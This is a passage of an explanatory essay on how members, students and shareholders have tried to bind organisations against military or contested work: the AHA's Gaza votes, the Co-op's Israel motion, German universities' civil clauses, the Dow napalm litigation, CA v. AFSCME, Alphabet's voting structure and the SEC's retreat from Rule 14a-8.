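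The veto also kept the question from the wider membership. The association has more than 10,000 members, according to AURDIP's *Historians’ Association Leadership Faces Backlash After Vetoing Gaza Resolution*, so the 516 who voted were about 5% of them at most. If the council's worry had been that the activists at the meeting did not represent the profession, it could have tested this by refusing to concur, which would have put the resolution to a vote of all members by mid-April. The council could not have overturned the result of that vote.

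The members tried again at the next conference, in Chicago. On 10 January 2026 they passed two resolutions with roughly 80% support, one condemning scholasticide in Gaza and the other opposing attacks on academic freedom in the United States, according to Jewish Voice for Peace's *JVP Academic Council Statement on the American Historical Association* (2026). The council stopped both. Bunk's *Historians Have a Duty to Condemn Scholasticide in Gaza* says the council blocked the Gaza resolution and vetoed the other, while Truthout's *AHA’s Leaders Vetoed Its Members’ Condemnation of Scholasticide in Gaza* calls the Gaza decision a second veto. All three sources criticize the council. Still, an objection based on the association's purpose looks weaker against a resolution about teaching and writing in American universities than against one about a war abroad.

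The members had won the same vote twice, but this gave them no more power over the council. They can slowly replace the council through elections, and four of its fifteen members had already sided with them in 2025.

### The Co-op's motion on trade with Israel

The Co-operative Group, known as the Co-op, is a British retailer with more than 2,300 food shops and about 6.5 million members, who own it. Members could vote at its 2025 annual meeting if they had spent at least £100 in its shops during 2024 or held certain other Co-op products, according to Scottish PSC's *Call for Co-op members to support motion at upcoming AGM* (2025). Individual members put forward a motion urging the board to show "moral courage and leadership", "cease all trading with Israel" and take all Israeli products off the shelves. They pointed out that the Co-op had been the first supermarket to boycott Russian products,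 a week after the invasion of Ukraine, as Fruitnet reports.

Before the vote, UK Lawyers for Israel, a group of volunteer lawyers, pressed the Co-op to remove the motion from the ballot, arguing that it contained false and defamatory statements and that the Co-op's own rules required the board to reject it (Retail Gazette's *Co-op members vote to boycott Israel* (2025)). The group's chief executive told Just Food that boycotting Israel alone, while the Co-op kept trading with other countries at war, would be "racist discrimination". The Co-op let the vote go ahead but published a response from the board and recommended that members read it before voting.

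The motion on Israel passed on 17 May with 72.8% in favour, but it was only advisory. The Co-op's *Motions* (2025) lists the full results, in which larger majorities did not make motions binding. A motion allowing up to £750,000 of political spending was binding with 69.1% in favour, while one on animal welfare was advisory despite winning 90%. The Co-op published no turnout with these percentages, so readers cannot tell from them how many of the 6.5 million members took part.

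Paul Neill, who campaigned for the Co-op members' motion to cease trading with Israel, claimed a "clear mandate" after the vote (*Co-op members have spoken*, 2025). The board was not obliged to carry out the motion, but promised to take the vote into account in a review of its sourcing policies (Food Manufacture, *Co-op members vote to cease trading with Israel*, 2025). A spokesperson told Asian Trader that the board listened to members but would always act in the interests of "our Co-op and our wider membership".

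In June the Co-op announced that it would stop sourcing from 17 countries, including Israel, because of widespread human rights abuses and breaches of international law. For Israeli goods, this came close to what the members had asked for. Their motion had named only Israel and demanded an end to all trade with it, but the board adopted a general test for suppliers and applied it to a list of countries. This made it harder to accuse the Co-op of singling Israel out. It also left the board in charge of the test, so the board could later take a country off the list without asking the members.

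It is unclear how much of this the vote caused, because the review was already under way when the result came in and the boycott of Russian goods had set a precedent. The voters were also customers who could shop elsewhere if the board ignored them, which gave them more leverage than historians and AI researchers have over their associations.

### Control of the ballot

Leaders can defeat a vote at several points, and they need only one of them.

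| Vote | Who decided whether it took place | Who wrote the question | Who decided what the result was worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| APA referendum, 2008 | Members, by petition | The sponsors | The council, its committees and the military's lawyers |
| IASEAI poll, 2026 | The leaders | The leaders, who issued no final text | The leaders, who set a two-thirds threshold |
| AHA resolution, 2025 | Members at the business meeting | The sponsors | The elected council |
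| Co-op motion, 2025 | The Co-op, under its rules for members' motions | The sponsors | The board |

The members did not control the result shown in the last column in any of these cases. The Co-op's members got most of what they wanted because the board chose to act. A vote binds leaders only if they cannot decide whether it is held, what the question is or whether the result counts.

One serious reason leaders want that control is low turnout. A few hundred committed people can win a vote at a meeting that most members never attend, and the whole organisation then has to accept the result. The usual remedy is a quorum, but if it is badly designed, opponents can defeat a measure by not voting. Suppose an association with 10,000 members requires at least 2,000 to vote, and 1,500 support a measure while 600 oppose it. If both groups vote, the measure passes. If the opponents stay away, it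 fails for lack of a quorum. Requiring a minimum number of votes in favour avoids this problem, and so does sending a disputed measure to the full membership, as the AHA's constitution allows.

Legal risk is harder to settle by vote, because the leaders, not the members who backed the motion, have to defend the organisation in court if the text is defamatory or the policy discriminates. This is a good reason to have someone check motions before the ballot, but a weaker reason to let the leaders check them alone, since they could use a doubtful legal objection to remove a motion they dislike.

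Leaders of scholarly and professional bodies also worry about neutrality. When the AHA makes a statement on a war, it speaks for the 88 who voted against as well as the 428 who voted in favour, and its council noted the "diversity of perspectives" among members when it explained the veto. IASEAI would have been taking one company's side against a government. Neutrality is a strong argument against making statements, but a weaker one against rules about an organisation's own conduct, because the organisation has to act one way or the other. The Co-op had to decide whether to stock Israeli goods, and an AI company has to decide whether to sell its models to an army.

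The Co-op's board also relied on its duty to the whole organisation, including members who had not voted. Directors of a Delaware company could make the same argument, and the board authority rule would support them. A binding vote on military work would therefore need a clause in the charter. Its drafters could settle the other objections before anyone knew which side would win, by setting the number of signatures that forces a ballot, the share of members who must vote in favour and the date on which the result takes effect.

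The AHA's procedure for measures that its council does not accept comes close to this. It sets a deadline, gives both sides equal time and makes the result binding. But the council can avoid the procedure by ruling a measure out of scope. To prevent that, the association would have to let someone else make that ruling.

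## German universities that ban military research in their statutes

The votes at the APA, the historians' association and the Co-op each concerned a single resolution. Many German universities have adopted a standing limit on military work, called a *Zivilklausel* (civil clause), which commits them to research for civil or peaceful purposes only. A university's governing bodies usually adopt the clause, often as part of the basic statute (*Grundordnung*), which is the университет's closest equivalent to a corporate charter. Each of Germany's sixteen states also has a higher education act, which ranks above the statutes of its public universities.

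### From a pledge in Bremen to a state law

The University of Bremen adopted the first civil clause at a German university in 1986, according to *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen*, an article in the left-leaning Berlin newspaper taz. The commitment was voluntary, and arguments over cooperation with arms companies continued for decades. In 2015 the state parliament put the clause into Bremen's higher education act, now section 7b of Land Bremen's *Bremisches Hochschulgesetz* (2023), which allows research, teaching and study only for peaceful purposes. The university can no longer drop the rule, because only the parliament can repeal it.

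About 70 universities, nearly one in five, had a civil clause in November 2025, according to taz's *Militärische Forschung an Unis*. The figure is rough. *Zivilklausel*, from the national radio broadcaster Deutschlandfunk, gave the same number in 2023 but also counted other voluntary commitments.

The wording varies widely. In 2008 the senate of the University of Kiel added a sentence to the preamble of its statute that commits the university to its founder's motto, "peace is the highest good". FH Münster's *Bestehende Zivilklauseln* (2018), a campaigners' list, includes this sentence, but it would be hard to refuse a research contract on that basis. The list also includes the statute of the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, which had allowed only peaceful purposes since 1956. When the centre merged with the local university, which had no civil clause, the rule continued to cover only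 the nuclear part.

State laws differ too. North Rhine-Westphalia required its universities to have a clause until 2019, when its parliament let each university decide whether to keep its own. In Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, the state government proposed a law in January 2026 under which universities would orient themselves towards "a peaceful and sustainable world". The opposition feared a retreat from arms research, but a ministry spokesman said the wording did not rule out such research, as MOPO's *Streit um Hochschulgesetz* reports.

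### The student ballot in Kassel

The University of Kassel adopted its clause in 2013. In the preamble to its statute, the university committed research, teaching and study "exclusively" to peaceful goals and appealed to researchers to work towards civil purposes. The city of Kassel is a centre of the German arms industry, where Rheinmetall and KNDS together employ about 4,700 people, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Änderung der Grundordnung* (2026).

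In the summer of 2026 the university's senate approved a weaker version of the clause at a first reading. It postponed the final vote until November so that the university could hold public discussions and design a procedure to help researchers assess their projects. Students opposed to the change used the time to organise a ballot of the whole student body in October. According to the dpa-AFX report *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel*, 82.3% voted to keep the existing clause and set up an independent ethics committee with binding powers, and 16.9% voted to abolish the clause. Turnout was 18.7%, or about 4,000 students, so roughly 15% of all students voted to keep the clause. In addition, 476 employees, including 50 professors, signed a petition in its favour.

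The ballot did not bind the senate, which changed the clause on 4 November. Professors hold 9 of its 17 seats, according to taz's *Studentenprotest an der Uni Kassel*, so they can outvote the students and all other staff combined. The new preamble commits the university to preserving peace, avoiding war and strengthening the democratic order. Research "should" serve peaceful purposes, but the senate removed the words "exclusively" and "civil". Researchers must consider how hard it is to separate civil from military uses, and the university will support them with its own procedure.

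Several dozen students then occupied a lecture hall. They asked the university's leaders either to hold another ballot on the change or to let them leave without consequences. The leaders refused both, and police cleared the hall at about 3.30 a.m. The police removed 47 students and are investigating all of them for trespass.

The clause the senate removed may not have bound anyone either. In July the university had told the news agency dpa that the statute had "only the character of an appeal", whatever its wording (reported in WNOZ's *Zivilklausel an Uni Kassel*). But an appeal can still discourage people, and both sides acted as if this one did. Some departments had been in contact with Rheinmetall and KNDS before the vote, though the university told taz that no contracts had resulted.

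### Who decides what counts as military

Most disputes concern dual-use research, which has both civil and military applications. If a university classifies projects by their possible uses, the ban covers far too much. Jan Wörner, the president of the German academy of engineering sciences, told Deutschlandfunk that satellite navigation, quantum technology and even the humanities can serve an army. If the university looks only at a project's stated purpose, a company can satisfy the rule by describing its project as civil.

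Bremen has interpreted "peaceful" broadly. taz reports that it counted work on satellite systems with military uses as peaceful, along with a professorship funded by the space and arms company OHB. It also allowed direct cooperation with the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, on the grounds that a defensive army is committed to peace. Under that reading, a clause that mentions only peaceful purposes excludes very little. The word "civil" is harder to interpret so broadly, which is why its removal in Kassel matters.

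Students at the Technical University of Berlin accused the university of breaking its clause against military research because it had helped to develop an uncrewed submarine with interchangeable parts. The naval arm of the arms manufacturer Thyssenkrupp led the project, whose official purpose was to explore the oceans and use their resources sparingly. But at a defence fair in 2019, the company had advertised that the submarine could lay mines and operate in "hunter-killer" mode. According to the students' statement in junge Welt's *Studentengruppen*, the university joined two years after that fair and received €914,849 from the federal economics ministry. In April 2025 the students demanded an internal investigation and an end to all work with the company. Seven months later, taz still described the university as an active partner in the project.

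The statute of the Technical University of Dresden commits the university to "high ethical standards" and to shaping "a peaceful world", which is looser than a ban on military research. The Israeli arms company Elbit asked the university to examine an engine of the type that powers Elbit's Hermes 900 drone, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza and Iran. A clear majority of the university's commission on responsibility in science opposed the request, but the rectorate, the university's executive, approved it, and a professor examined the engine.

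Students learned of this only from leaked documents, described in taz's *Rüstungsforschung an Hochschulen*. The rector gave no reason for overruling the commission. The rectorate filed a criminal complaint over the leak and planned to appoint new members to the commission. Dresden had a written standard and a review before the work began, which is more than the APA had in 2008, but the commission could only advise. The Kassel students had asked for a committee with binding powers, which would have solved this problem.

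### Freedom of research as a limit on the ban

A binding committee would also be limited by the German constitution, which guarantees freedom of research and which a university statute cannot override. The Goethe University in Frankfurt has kept its clause, under which research serves "civil and peaceful purposes". But its spokesman said in WNOZ's *Diese Hochschulen in Hessen halten an Zivilklausel fest* that the statute cannot restrict researchers' wide choice of subjects. The Technical University of Darmstadt treats its clause as an ethical guideline and says it does not rule out military research in principle. Geisenheim, the third university in the state of Hesse that still has a clause, specialises in wine and horticulture and has little reason to apply it.

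Opponents of civil clauses call them unconstitutional. The association of German university professors took this position in 2014, as a speaker noted in the Bavarian parliament's debate on the subject (Bayerischer Landtag's *Protokollauszug 26. Plenum* (2024)). Opponents argue that a university that bans a field of research restricts the freedom of academics who want to work in it.

Supporters reply that a clause protects freedom. Tim Sültenfuß, a Left party politician in Bremen, told taz that it shelters academics from growing pressure to join military research. Students in Kassel feared that departments would come to depend on money from arms companies. Departments short of funds do face this danger, but a clause is too broad a remedy, because it also stops researchers who would choose military work without any pressure. A rule on who may fund research would address the dependence more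 directly. Wörner, who wants to abolish the clauses, also opposes arms-industry funding of research.

If a company banned weapons work in its charter, the ban would not have to give way to an employee who objected, because its engineers have no constitutional right to build weapons with the company's equipment.

### Bavaria's law against civil clauses

In July 2024 Bavaria's parliament passed a law to support the Bundeswehr. One provision bars universities from restricting research to civil uses, and another allows research results to be used for the military purposes of Germany and its NATO allies. Universities also "should" cooperate with the Bundeswehr. A further sentence required them to cooperate if the state's science ministry found, at the Bundeswehr's request, that national security made it necessary.

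Whereas the Pentagon had to press Anthropic to drop its red lines, Bavaria could simply overrule its universities by statute.

The GEW, a union of teachers and academics, and more than 200 other claimants challenged the law in February 2025 through a *Popularklage*, which lets anyone ask the Bavarian Constitutional Court to strike down a state law that violates basic rights in the state's constitution. They argued that a university's freedom includes the right to set its own ethical standards and choose its research partners. The state government replied that the law was merely a "ban on a ban" that left every academic free to refuse military work. It added that a university could still focus mainly on non-military research, as long as it did not exclude military research.

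In *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026*, the Bavarian Constitutional Court struck down the duty to cooperate, because only the federal parliament may legislate on defence, but upheld the milder sentence that universities "should" cooperate. The head of the state chancellery called the court's objection purely formal. The court also found a violation of academic freedom, but it based this on the state's lack of power to pass such a law.

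The court dismissed the challenge to the ban on civil clauses as inadmissible, before reaching the merits. It held that the ban could not infringe individual academics' freedom, because it removed a restriction on them and they could still choose to do only civil research. It also held that universities could not rely on academic freedom, because a civil clause excludes certain research instead of protecting researchers' independence.

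That left the universities' right to govern themselves, which the Bavarian constitution guarantees in a separate article. The court accepted that the ban affected their power to write their own statutes. But it held that only a holder of that right could claim a violation, and no university or faculty was among the claimants. It did not decide whether universities can enforce the right in court, or whether the ban would violate it. Stemmler, in *Zum Abschuss freigegeben*, reported that the government may now forbid civil clauses. In practice it can, but a university might still challenge the ban on this ground.

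A Bavarian university could therefore still sue, though none seems likely to. A peace campaigner quoted by Stemmler said no university in Bavaria had a civil clause, and the science minister said the universities wanted to cooperate with the Bundeswehr. Sonntagsblatt's *Hochschulen müssen nicht mit Bundeswehr kooperieren* reports that the claimants said they would study the ruling and discuss further steps. The campaigner's organisation planned to ask individual academics to pledge to do only civil research. The court's reasoning protects such pledges, but each would bind only the person who made it.

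### The pressure to drop clauses elsewhere

*Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung* (Brosius, Ossenkopf-Okada and Scheffran, 2026), a critical account, reports that calls for universities to serve military goals have grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2023 Friedrich Merz, then leader of the opposition, called for civil clauses to be abolished. He is now chancellor, and his coalition has promised to fund security and defence research. Hesse's science minister, Timon Gremmels, urged universities to reconsider their clauses but left the decision to them, according to inSüdthüringen's *Zivilklausel an Uni Kassel*. He also wanted as much as possible of the extra billions for the Bundeswehr to create jobs in Germany, which would need graduates trained there. After Kassel's decision, 3 of Hesse's 14 public universities still have a clause.

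The main argument for dropping the clauses is defence. Wörner argues that a country needs innovation to defend itself well, and that innovation comes from research. Chris Hüppmeier, who spoke for a congress of the clauses' supporters, doubts that anyone can confine the results to defence. His doubt has some basis, since a university has little control over a technology once a company has developed and sold it. But the same is true of much civil research, which the clauses allow.

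Even Bremen's clause, which has the strongest legal form, is now in danger. Henrike Müller, the Green politician who proposed the 2015 law, is now the state's science minister and calls the clause out of date. She commissioned a legal opinion from Volker Epping, a law professor, who concluded in July 2026 that the clause was unconstitutional. Taz points out that the University of Hannover, where Epping is president, already does military research. In September, the parliament rejected a motion to delete the clause, but the Greens have since decided to campaign to abolish it at the next state election. The Social Democrats and the Left still support the clause.

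Two opposition parties, the conservative CDU and the liberal FDP, announced on 3 December 2026 that they would challenge the clause in Bremen's constitutional court rather than wait for the election. Putting the clause into state law protected it from the university's leaders, but it also gave these parties a statute they could challenge in court.

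## Shareholder votes on military and surveillance sales

Shareholders can remove directors, so they have more formal power than the students in Kassel or the members of the historians' association had. They have tried to use that power against military sales since at least the Vietnam War, when a group of doctors asked Dow Chemical's shareholders to vote on napalm.

### Napalm at Dow Chemical

In March 1968 the Medical Committee for Human Rights, a civil rights organisation, owned five donated shares in Dow, a Delaware company. Dow made napalm, an incendiary weapon that American forces were using in Vietnam. The committee's chairman, Quentin Young, wrote to the company proposing a shareholder resolution asking the board to propose a charter amendment. The amendment would allow Dow to sell napalm only to buyers who gave "reasonable assurance" that they would not use it on people. Young's main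 concern was human life, but he added that napalm was making it harder for Dow to recruit good graduates and was hurting its business abroad.

Most shareholders do not attend annual meetings. They vote by proxy, using a proxy statement that lists the business of the meeting. The doctors wanted their resolution in the proxy statement because Dow would then have to send it to every shareholder at its own expense. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, requires companies under Rule 14a-8 to include shareholders' proposals unless an exception applies.

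Dow replied that the proposal had come too late for 1968, and the following January it said it would leave the proposal out of the 1969 statement as well. The doctors then conceded that managers could choose the company's customers, but argued that its owners could decide what it made. Their revised proposal asked the board only to "consider the advisability" of a charter amendment against making napalm. They also accepted that any such clause would be subject to the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government require companies to give priority to defence orders.

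Dow relied on two exceptions, arguing that the proposal concerned the company's ordinary business and that the doctors were promoting a general political cause. The SEC sided with Dow without explaining which argument it accepted. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *Medical Committee for Human Rights v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1970). The judges pointed out that the two exceptions together could exclude almost any proposal as either too specific or too general. They also noted that Delaware law expressly lets a company amend its charter to change the nature of its business.

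The judges doubted that Dow's managers were exercising business judgment. The managers had said publicly, including in company publications, that napalm earned little and hurt recruitment. They said they kept making it because they thought it was right. The court saw a clear difference between leaving commercial decisions to experts and letting managers use a large company's resources to pursue their own political views. It sent the case back to the SEC for a reasoned decision.

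The SEC appealed. In the meantime Dow put the proposal in its 1971 proxy statement but insisted that it did not have to. Less than 3% of the voting shareholders supported it, so SEC rules allowed Dow to leave out the same proposal for the next three years. In January 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court therefore held that the case was moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide. The Court thought it very doubtful that the doctors would try again after three years and that Dow would refuse again. Justice William O. Douglas dissented because Dow had included the proposal only once and still claimed the right to refuse.

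The Supreme Court also vacated the appeals court's judgment, so the appeals court's generous view of shareholders' rights was no longer binding. Even a unanimous vote in 1971 would not have stopped the napalm sales. The doctors were right to target the corporate charter, but only the directors could start the process of amending it, and the proposal only asked them to consider doing so.

### Why most proposals only advise

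Shareholder proposals to American companies are still usually requests. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* describes them as "almost always nonbinding". This is because the federal rule lets a company exclude a proposal that is not a proper subject for shareholders under the law of its state of incorporation, and an order to the board about how to run the business conflicts with the board authority rule. An advisory proposal avoids this conflict. National Law Review describes a note to the SEC's rule under which the agency's staff are to assume that a proposal drafted as a recommendation is proper.

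Shareholders can adopt a bylaw without the board's consent, but until Delaware's highest court took up the question in 2008, it was unclear how far such a bylaw could bind the board.

### The ruling in CA v. AFSCME

The dispute was over election expenses. Shareholders who nominate their own candidates for a board pay for the campaign themselves, while the company pays for the board's candidates. The pension plan of AFSCME, a union of public employees, owned shares in the software company CA and proposed a bylaw to change this. Under the bylaw, the board "shall cause the corporation to reimburse" the reasonable expenses of shareholders who nominated candidates, if at least one of those candidates won and fewer than half of the seats were contested. The reimbursement could not exceed what the company had spent on the election.

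CA asked the SEC's staff whether it could leave the bylaw out of its proxy statement. It enclosed an opinion from a Delaware law firm that the bylaw was unlawful, and AFSCME replied with one from another Delaware firm that it was lawful. The SEC then referred the matter to Delaware's supreme court, which it had never done before. The court heard argument on 9 July 2008 and ruled eight days later.

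In *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court held that AFSCME's proposed bylaw was a proper subject for shareholder action, but that adopting it would cause CA to break Delaware law. AFSCME therefore lost the case.

On the first question, the court had to reconcile two sections of the Delaware Code. Section 109 gives shareholders a power to make bylaws that only the legislature can take away, while section 141(a) contains the board authority rule. CA argued that any limit on the directors' power therefore had to be in the charter. The court rejected this because almost every bylaw limits the board in some way, so CA's reading would leave shareholders with no power to make bylaws.

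The court distinguished process from substance. A bylaw may set out how the board makes decisions, but may not dictate "specific substantive business decisions". The judges admitted that they could not draw a bright line. In their example, a bylaw requiring directors to meet in person at headquarters would force the company to pay for travel, but would still be about process. They considered the context and purpose of AFSCME's bylaw as well as its wording, and concluded that it regulated the election of directors, in which shareholders have a legitimate interest.

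The answer to the second question depended on the directors' fiduciary duties, their legal obligations of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Because no one had yet applied the bylaw to real events, the court considered any situation in which it might operate. It imagined a competitor getting a few of its own people elected to CA's board so they could pass on trade secrets. The directors' duties might then require them to refuse a payment that the bylaw required.

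Delaware's courts had already struck down contracts that restricted directors in this way. In one case, directors had promised a favoured bidder not to talk to a rival who might offer more. In another, a board had adopted a takeover defence that its successors could not remove for six months. AFSCME argued that its bylaw did not force directors to breach a duty, because it removed the subject from their control. The court thought this was only a difference in wording, and that it did not matter whether shareholders or directors imposed the limit.

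The bylaw failed because it had no "fiduciary out", an exception allowing the board to refuse payment when its duties required it to. The court told the bylaw's supporters that they could put the same rule in CA's charter or ask the legislature to change the law. In 2009 the legislature amended the Delaware Code, which now expressly permits bylaws on reimbursing election expenses.

### A bylaw against autonomous targeting

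If the shareholders of a Delaware AI company adopted a bylaw reading "the company shall not sell AI for autonomous targeting", it would probably fail the first of the two tests. AFSCME's bylaw was also worded as an order, but it passed that test because it served the election of directors. A ban on a product has no connection to how the board is chosen or how it meets. It decides in advance what the company will sell and to whom, which is the kind of business decision the court reserved for directors.

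Such a bylaw would also have trouble with the second test. If a company were close to bankruptcy and only a targeting contract could save it, its directors might conclude that their duties required them to sign. The judges in 2008 said they would normally presume a bylaw valid and look at the facts, so a court hearing a real dispute would be less strict than they were. But a judge would not need many facts to find a conflict, because the bylaw's purpose is to make the board turn down money.

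The drafters could add the exception "unless the board determines that its fiduciary duties require otherwise". This would help with the second test but not the first. It would also make the rule ineffective, because the directors would decide when the exception applied, and a board that wanted the contract could record that its duties required it.

A bylaw about process has a better chance of being upheld. For example, it could require a unanimous vote, at a meeting every director attends, before the company signs a contract for autonomous targeting. Decades ago, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a broader bylaw that required full attendance and unanimity for any board action. A single director could then block the contract, so anyone able to elect one sympathetic director would have a veto over this line of business, which is much more power than an advisory vote gives shareholders.

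The approach has two weaknesses. A court that looks at purpose could decide that a unanimity rule for one product is meant as a ban. Where the charter lets directors amend the bylaws, as CA's did, the board could also try to repeal the rule. Delaware specifically forbids boards to undo shareholder bylaws on the votes needed to elect directors, but that protection would not cover a rule about weapons contracts. A charter clause would avoid both problems.

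### Votes at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet

Shareholders of the large technology companies have mostly used advisory proposals to challenge military and surveillance sales. In 2019 Amazon's shareholders voted on two proposals about Rekognition, the facial recognition software the company was selling to police forces. Civil liberties groups had warned that the software made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces and would make mass surveillance easier. One proposal asked Amazon to stop selling the software to governments unless the board found, on independent evidence, that it did not contribute to violations of civil and human rights. The other asked only for an independent study.

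Microsoft shareholders voted in December 2025 on how the company checks whether customers use its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. The vote followed a report in *The Guardian* that an Israeli military intelligence unit had used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

Alphabet's shareholders voted on ten shareholder proposals in June 2026, and the board opposed them all. The one closest to military work was a request for a report on how gaps in Google's policies could lead its products to facilitate surveillance, profiling and "targeting" by governments. Its supporters, whose statement appears in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), cited Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. They argued that Google had accepted terms that limit its ability to restrict how the government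 uses the service, in apparent conflict with its own acceptable use policy.

Alphabet's results in the table come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. The figures in brackets are its estimates of the result without the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and belong almost entirely to insiders. These estimates assume that every Class B holder voted with the board.

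| Company and year | Request | In favour | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2019 | Stop selling facial recognition to governments unless the board finds it safe for civil and human rights | 2.4% | Board opposed it; in June 2020 Amazon suspended police use for a year, and later extended this indefinitely |
| Amazon, 2019 | Commission an independent study of the software's effect on privacy and civil rights | 27.5% | Board opposed it |
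| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on how well its human rights checks detect misuse by customers | About a quarter | Board opposed it; Microsoft had already cut off some services to the Israeli unit in September |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on how its products could facilitate government surveillance and targeting | 6.0% (18.5%) | Board opposed it and called the report duplicative |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Give a board committee formal oversight of AI and its risks to human rights | 3.7% (11.5%) | Board opposed it, saying that the full board already oversees AI |
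| Alphabet, 2026 | Give every share one vote | 31.1% (95.9%) | Board opposed it, saying that the share structure protects long-term planning |

Amazon's shareholders cast more than ten times as many votes for a study of the software as for restricting its sale, on the same day. A large investor can vote for a report without giving up any revenue, and can defend the vote to clients as a way to learn about a risk. The low vote for restricting sales, close to Dow's in 1971, suggests that few shareholders want to take a line of business away from management, even when the vote is only advisory.

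Amazon and Microsoft both restricted a customer's use of their products, but it is hard to credit the shareholder votes. Amazon announced its suspension during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, a year after its shareholders had rejected the ban. Microsoft acted after the press reports and protests by its staff, more than two months before its shareholders voted. The proposals may have added to the pressure, but they did not decide the outcome, and neither company gave its shareholders any power over whether the restrictions would last.

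Under the SEC's current rule, a proposal needs 5% support in its first year for its sponsors to be sure of bringing it back. The surveillance proposal at Alphabet narrowly cleared that threshold, and the one on AI oversight did not.

### The votes of Alphabet's founders

Alphabet's shareholders face an obstacle that Amazon's and Microsoft's do not, because its two founders together hold a majority of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of the Class B shares. According to the proxy statement, Page held 27.4% of all votes and Brin 25.3% on 6 April 2026.

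On that date Alphabet had about 5,824 million Class A shares with one vote each and 836 million Class B shares with ten votes each, for a total of 14,181 million votes. The founders held 7,480 million of these, or 52.7%, and everyone else held 6,702 million. A majority of all votes is just over 7,091 million. A proposal that both founders oppose therefore cannot reach a majority, because it would need 105.8% of the votes they do not hold.

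The actual threshold is a majority of the votes present at the meeting, which makes it even harder for the other shareholders to pass a proposal, because some of them never vote. About 12,370 million votes counted on each shareholder proposal in June 2026. If the founders cast all of theirs, the others had 4,890 million votes and needed 6,185 million, or about 126% of what they had.

A proposal could pass if either Page or Brin supported it. If every share voted, it would also need about 48% of the other shareholders' votes with Page's support, or about 52% with Brin's. Issuing new shares could also dilute the founders' voting power, but only slowly. In June, Alphabet (2026) announced a plan to raise $80 billion by selling equity. Even if it sold only Class A shares, at about $298 each, the average price of its non-voting shares in March, Page and Brin would still have about 51.8% of the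 votes.

The proposal to give every share one vote would remove the obstacle, but the same two people can block it. It won 30.6% of the vote in 2025 and 31.1% in 2026, although nearly all the shareholders outside the Class B group seem to have supported it. Alphabet's board defends the current structure, saying it protects the company from short-term pressure and lets managers take large risks, such as its early investment in AI.

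Alphabet's supervoting shares could also protect a ban on military work. If the board proposed adding the ban to the charter, Page and Brin would have enough votes to approve it on their own, and no later board could remove it without their votes. A shareholder campaign against weapons work at Alphabet therefore has to persuade Page and Brin.

### The SEC withdraws

Even the advisory vote has been in doubt since late 2025. For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal could ask the SEC's staff for a "no-action letter", which said they would not recommend enforcement if it did. The staff thus informally judged which proposals companies could exclude. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, has since removed them from that role in stages.

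In a speech on 9 October 2025, Atkins questioned whether advisory proposals are lawful subjects for a shareholder vote at Delaware companies. He had "high confidence" that the staff would let a company exclude a proposal if it made this argument and a lawyer's opinion supported it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Companies had rarely won on this ground before. DLA Piper's *SEC signals potentially significant changes to Rule 14a-8 shareholder proposal process* (2025) counts about 38 requests in ten years to exclude a proposal as improper under state law, of which the staff granted four.

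On 17 November the SEC staff announced that they would stop giving substantive answers to almost all requests, though they would still answer this question about advisory proposals (Cahill Gordon & Reindel's *SEC severely curtails its review of 14a-8 shareholder proposal exclusions*). A company could still obtain a letter of "no objection" by stating that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, but the staff would not check its reasoning (Mondaq's *SEC to defer to companies excluding most Rule 14a-8 shareholder proposals*). In December President Trump ordered the SEC to review all its rules and guidance on shareholder proposals.

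Shareholders who disagreed with an exclusion now had to go to court, and six lawsuits followed in the 2025–26 season. Atkins took this low number as proof that companies and shareholders could manage without the staff (EIN Presswire, *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*, 2026). It could also mean that few sponsors thought an advisory vote was worth the cost of a lawsuit, although companies excluded about the same share of proposals as in earlier years. On 14 August 2026 the staff stopped answering altogether, even on state law (Keel, May and Pustulka, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, 2026).

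A month later, on 16 September, the commission proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. Its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), argues that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency and puts it in the position of judging state law. Comments were due around 20 November. The old rule remains in force until the SEC adopts a final version, but the agency's staff no longer settle disputes under it.

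If the SEC rescinds the rule, state law and each company's own documents will determine whether a proposal reaches the ballot. Ballotpedia notes that investors in Texas companies could need as much as $1 million in shares to file a proposal, compared with $2,000 under the SEC's rule. Shareholders could still campaign at their own expense, but the SEC also wants to give companies more freedom to vote the proxies they collect as they choose on such proposals, unless a shareholder opts out. The Medical Committee, with its five shares, would have had little chance under these arrangements.

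Atkins's argument about Delaware law starts from the SEC's rule, which lets a company exclude any shareholder proposal that is not a proper subject under state law. Delaware's statute, he argues, gives shareholders votes on particular matters, such as electing directors and amending the charter, but no general right to vote on advice to the board. If shareholders have no such right, an advisory proposal is not a proper subject, and the company may exclude it.

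Atkins's argument is weak where it moves from "no right" to "not proper". A statute that does not mention advice does not forbid it, and the SEC long held that a request is proper because it leaves the board free to decide. Atkins cited some Delaware practitioners, but other lawyers can reasonably read the statute the other way. The Delaware Supreme Court did not address advisory votes in the CA case because AFSCME's bylaw was mandatory. Shareholders cannot order a board to stop selling targeting software, because that would interfere with management. If a court accepted Atkins's argument, they would also be unable to insist on a vote advising the board to stop, because advice has no legal effect.

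### Should shareholders decide?

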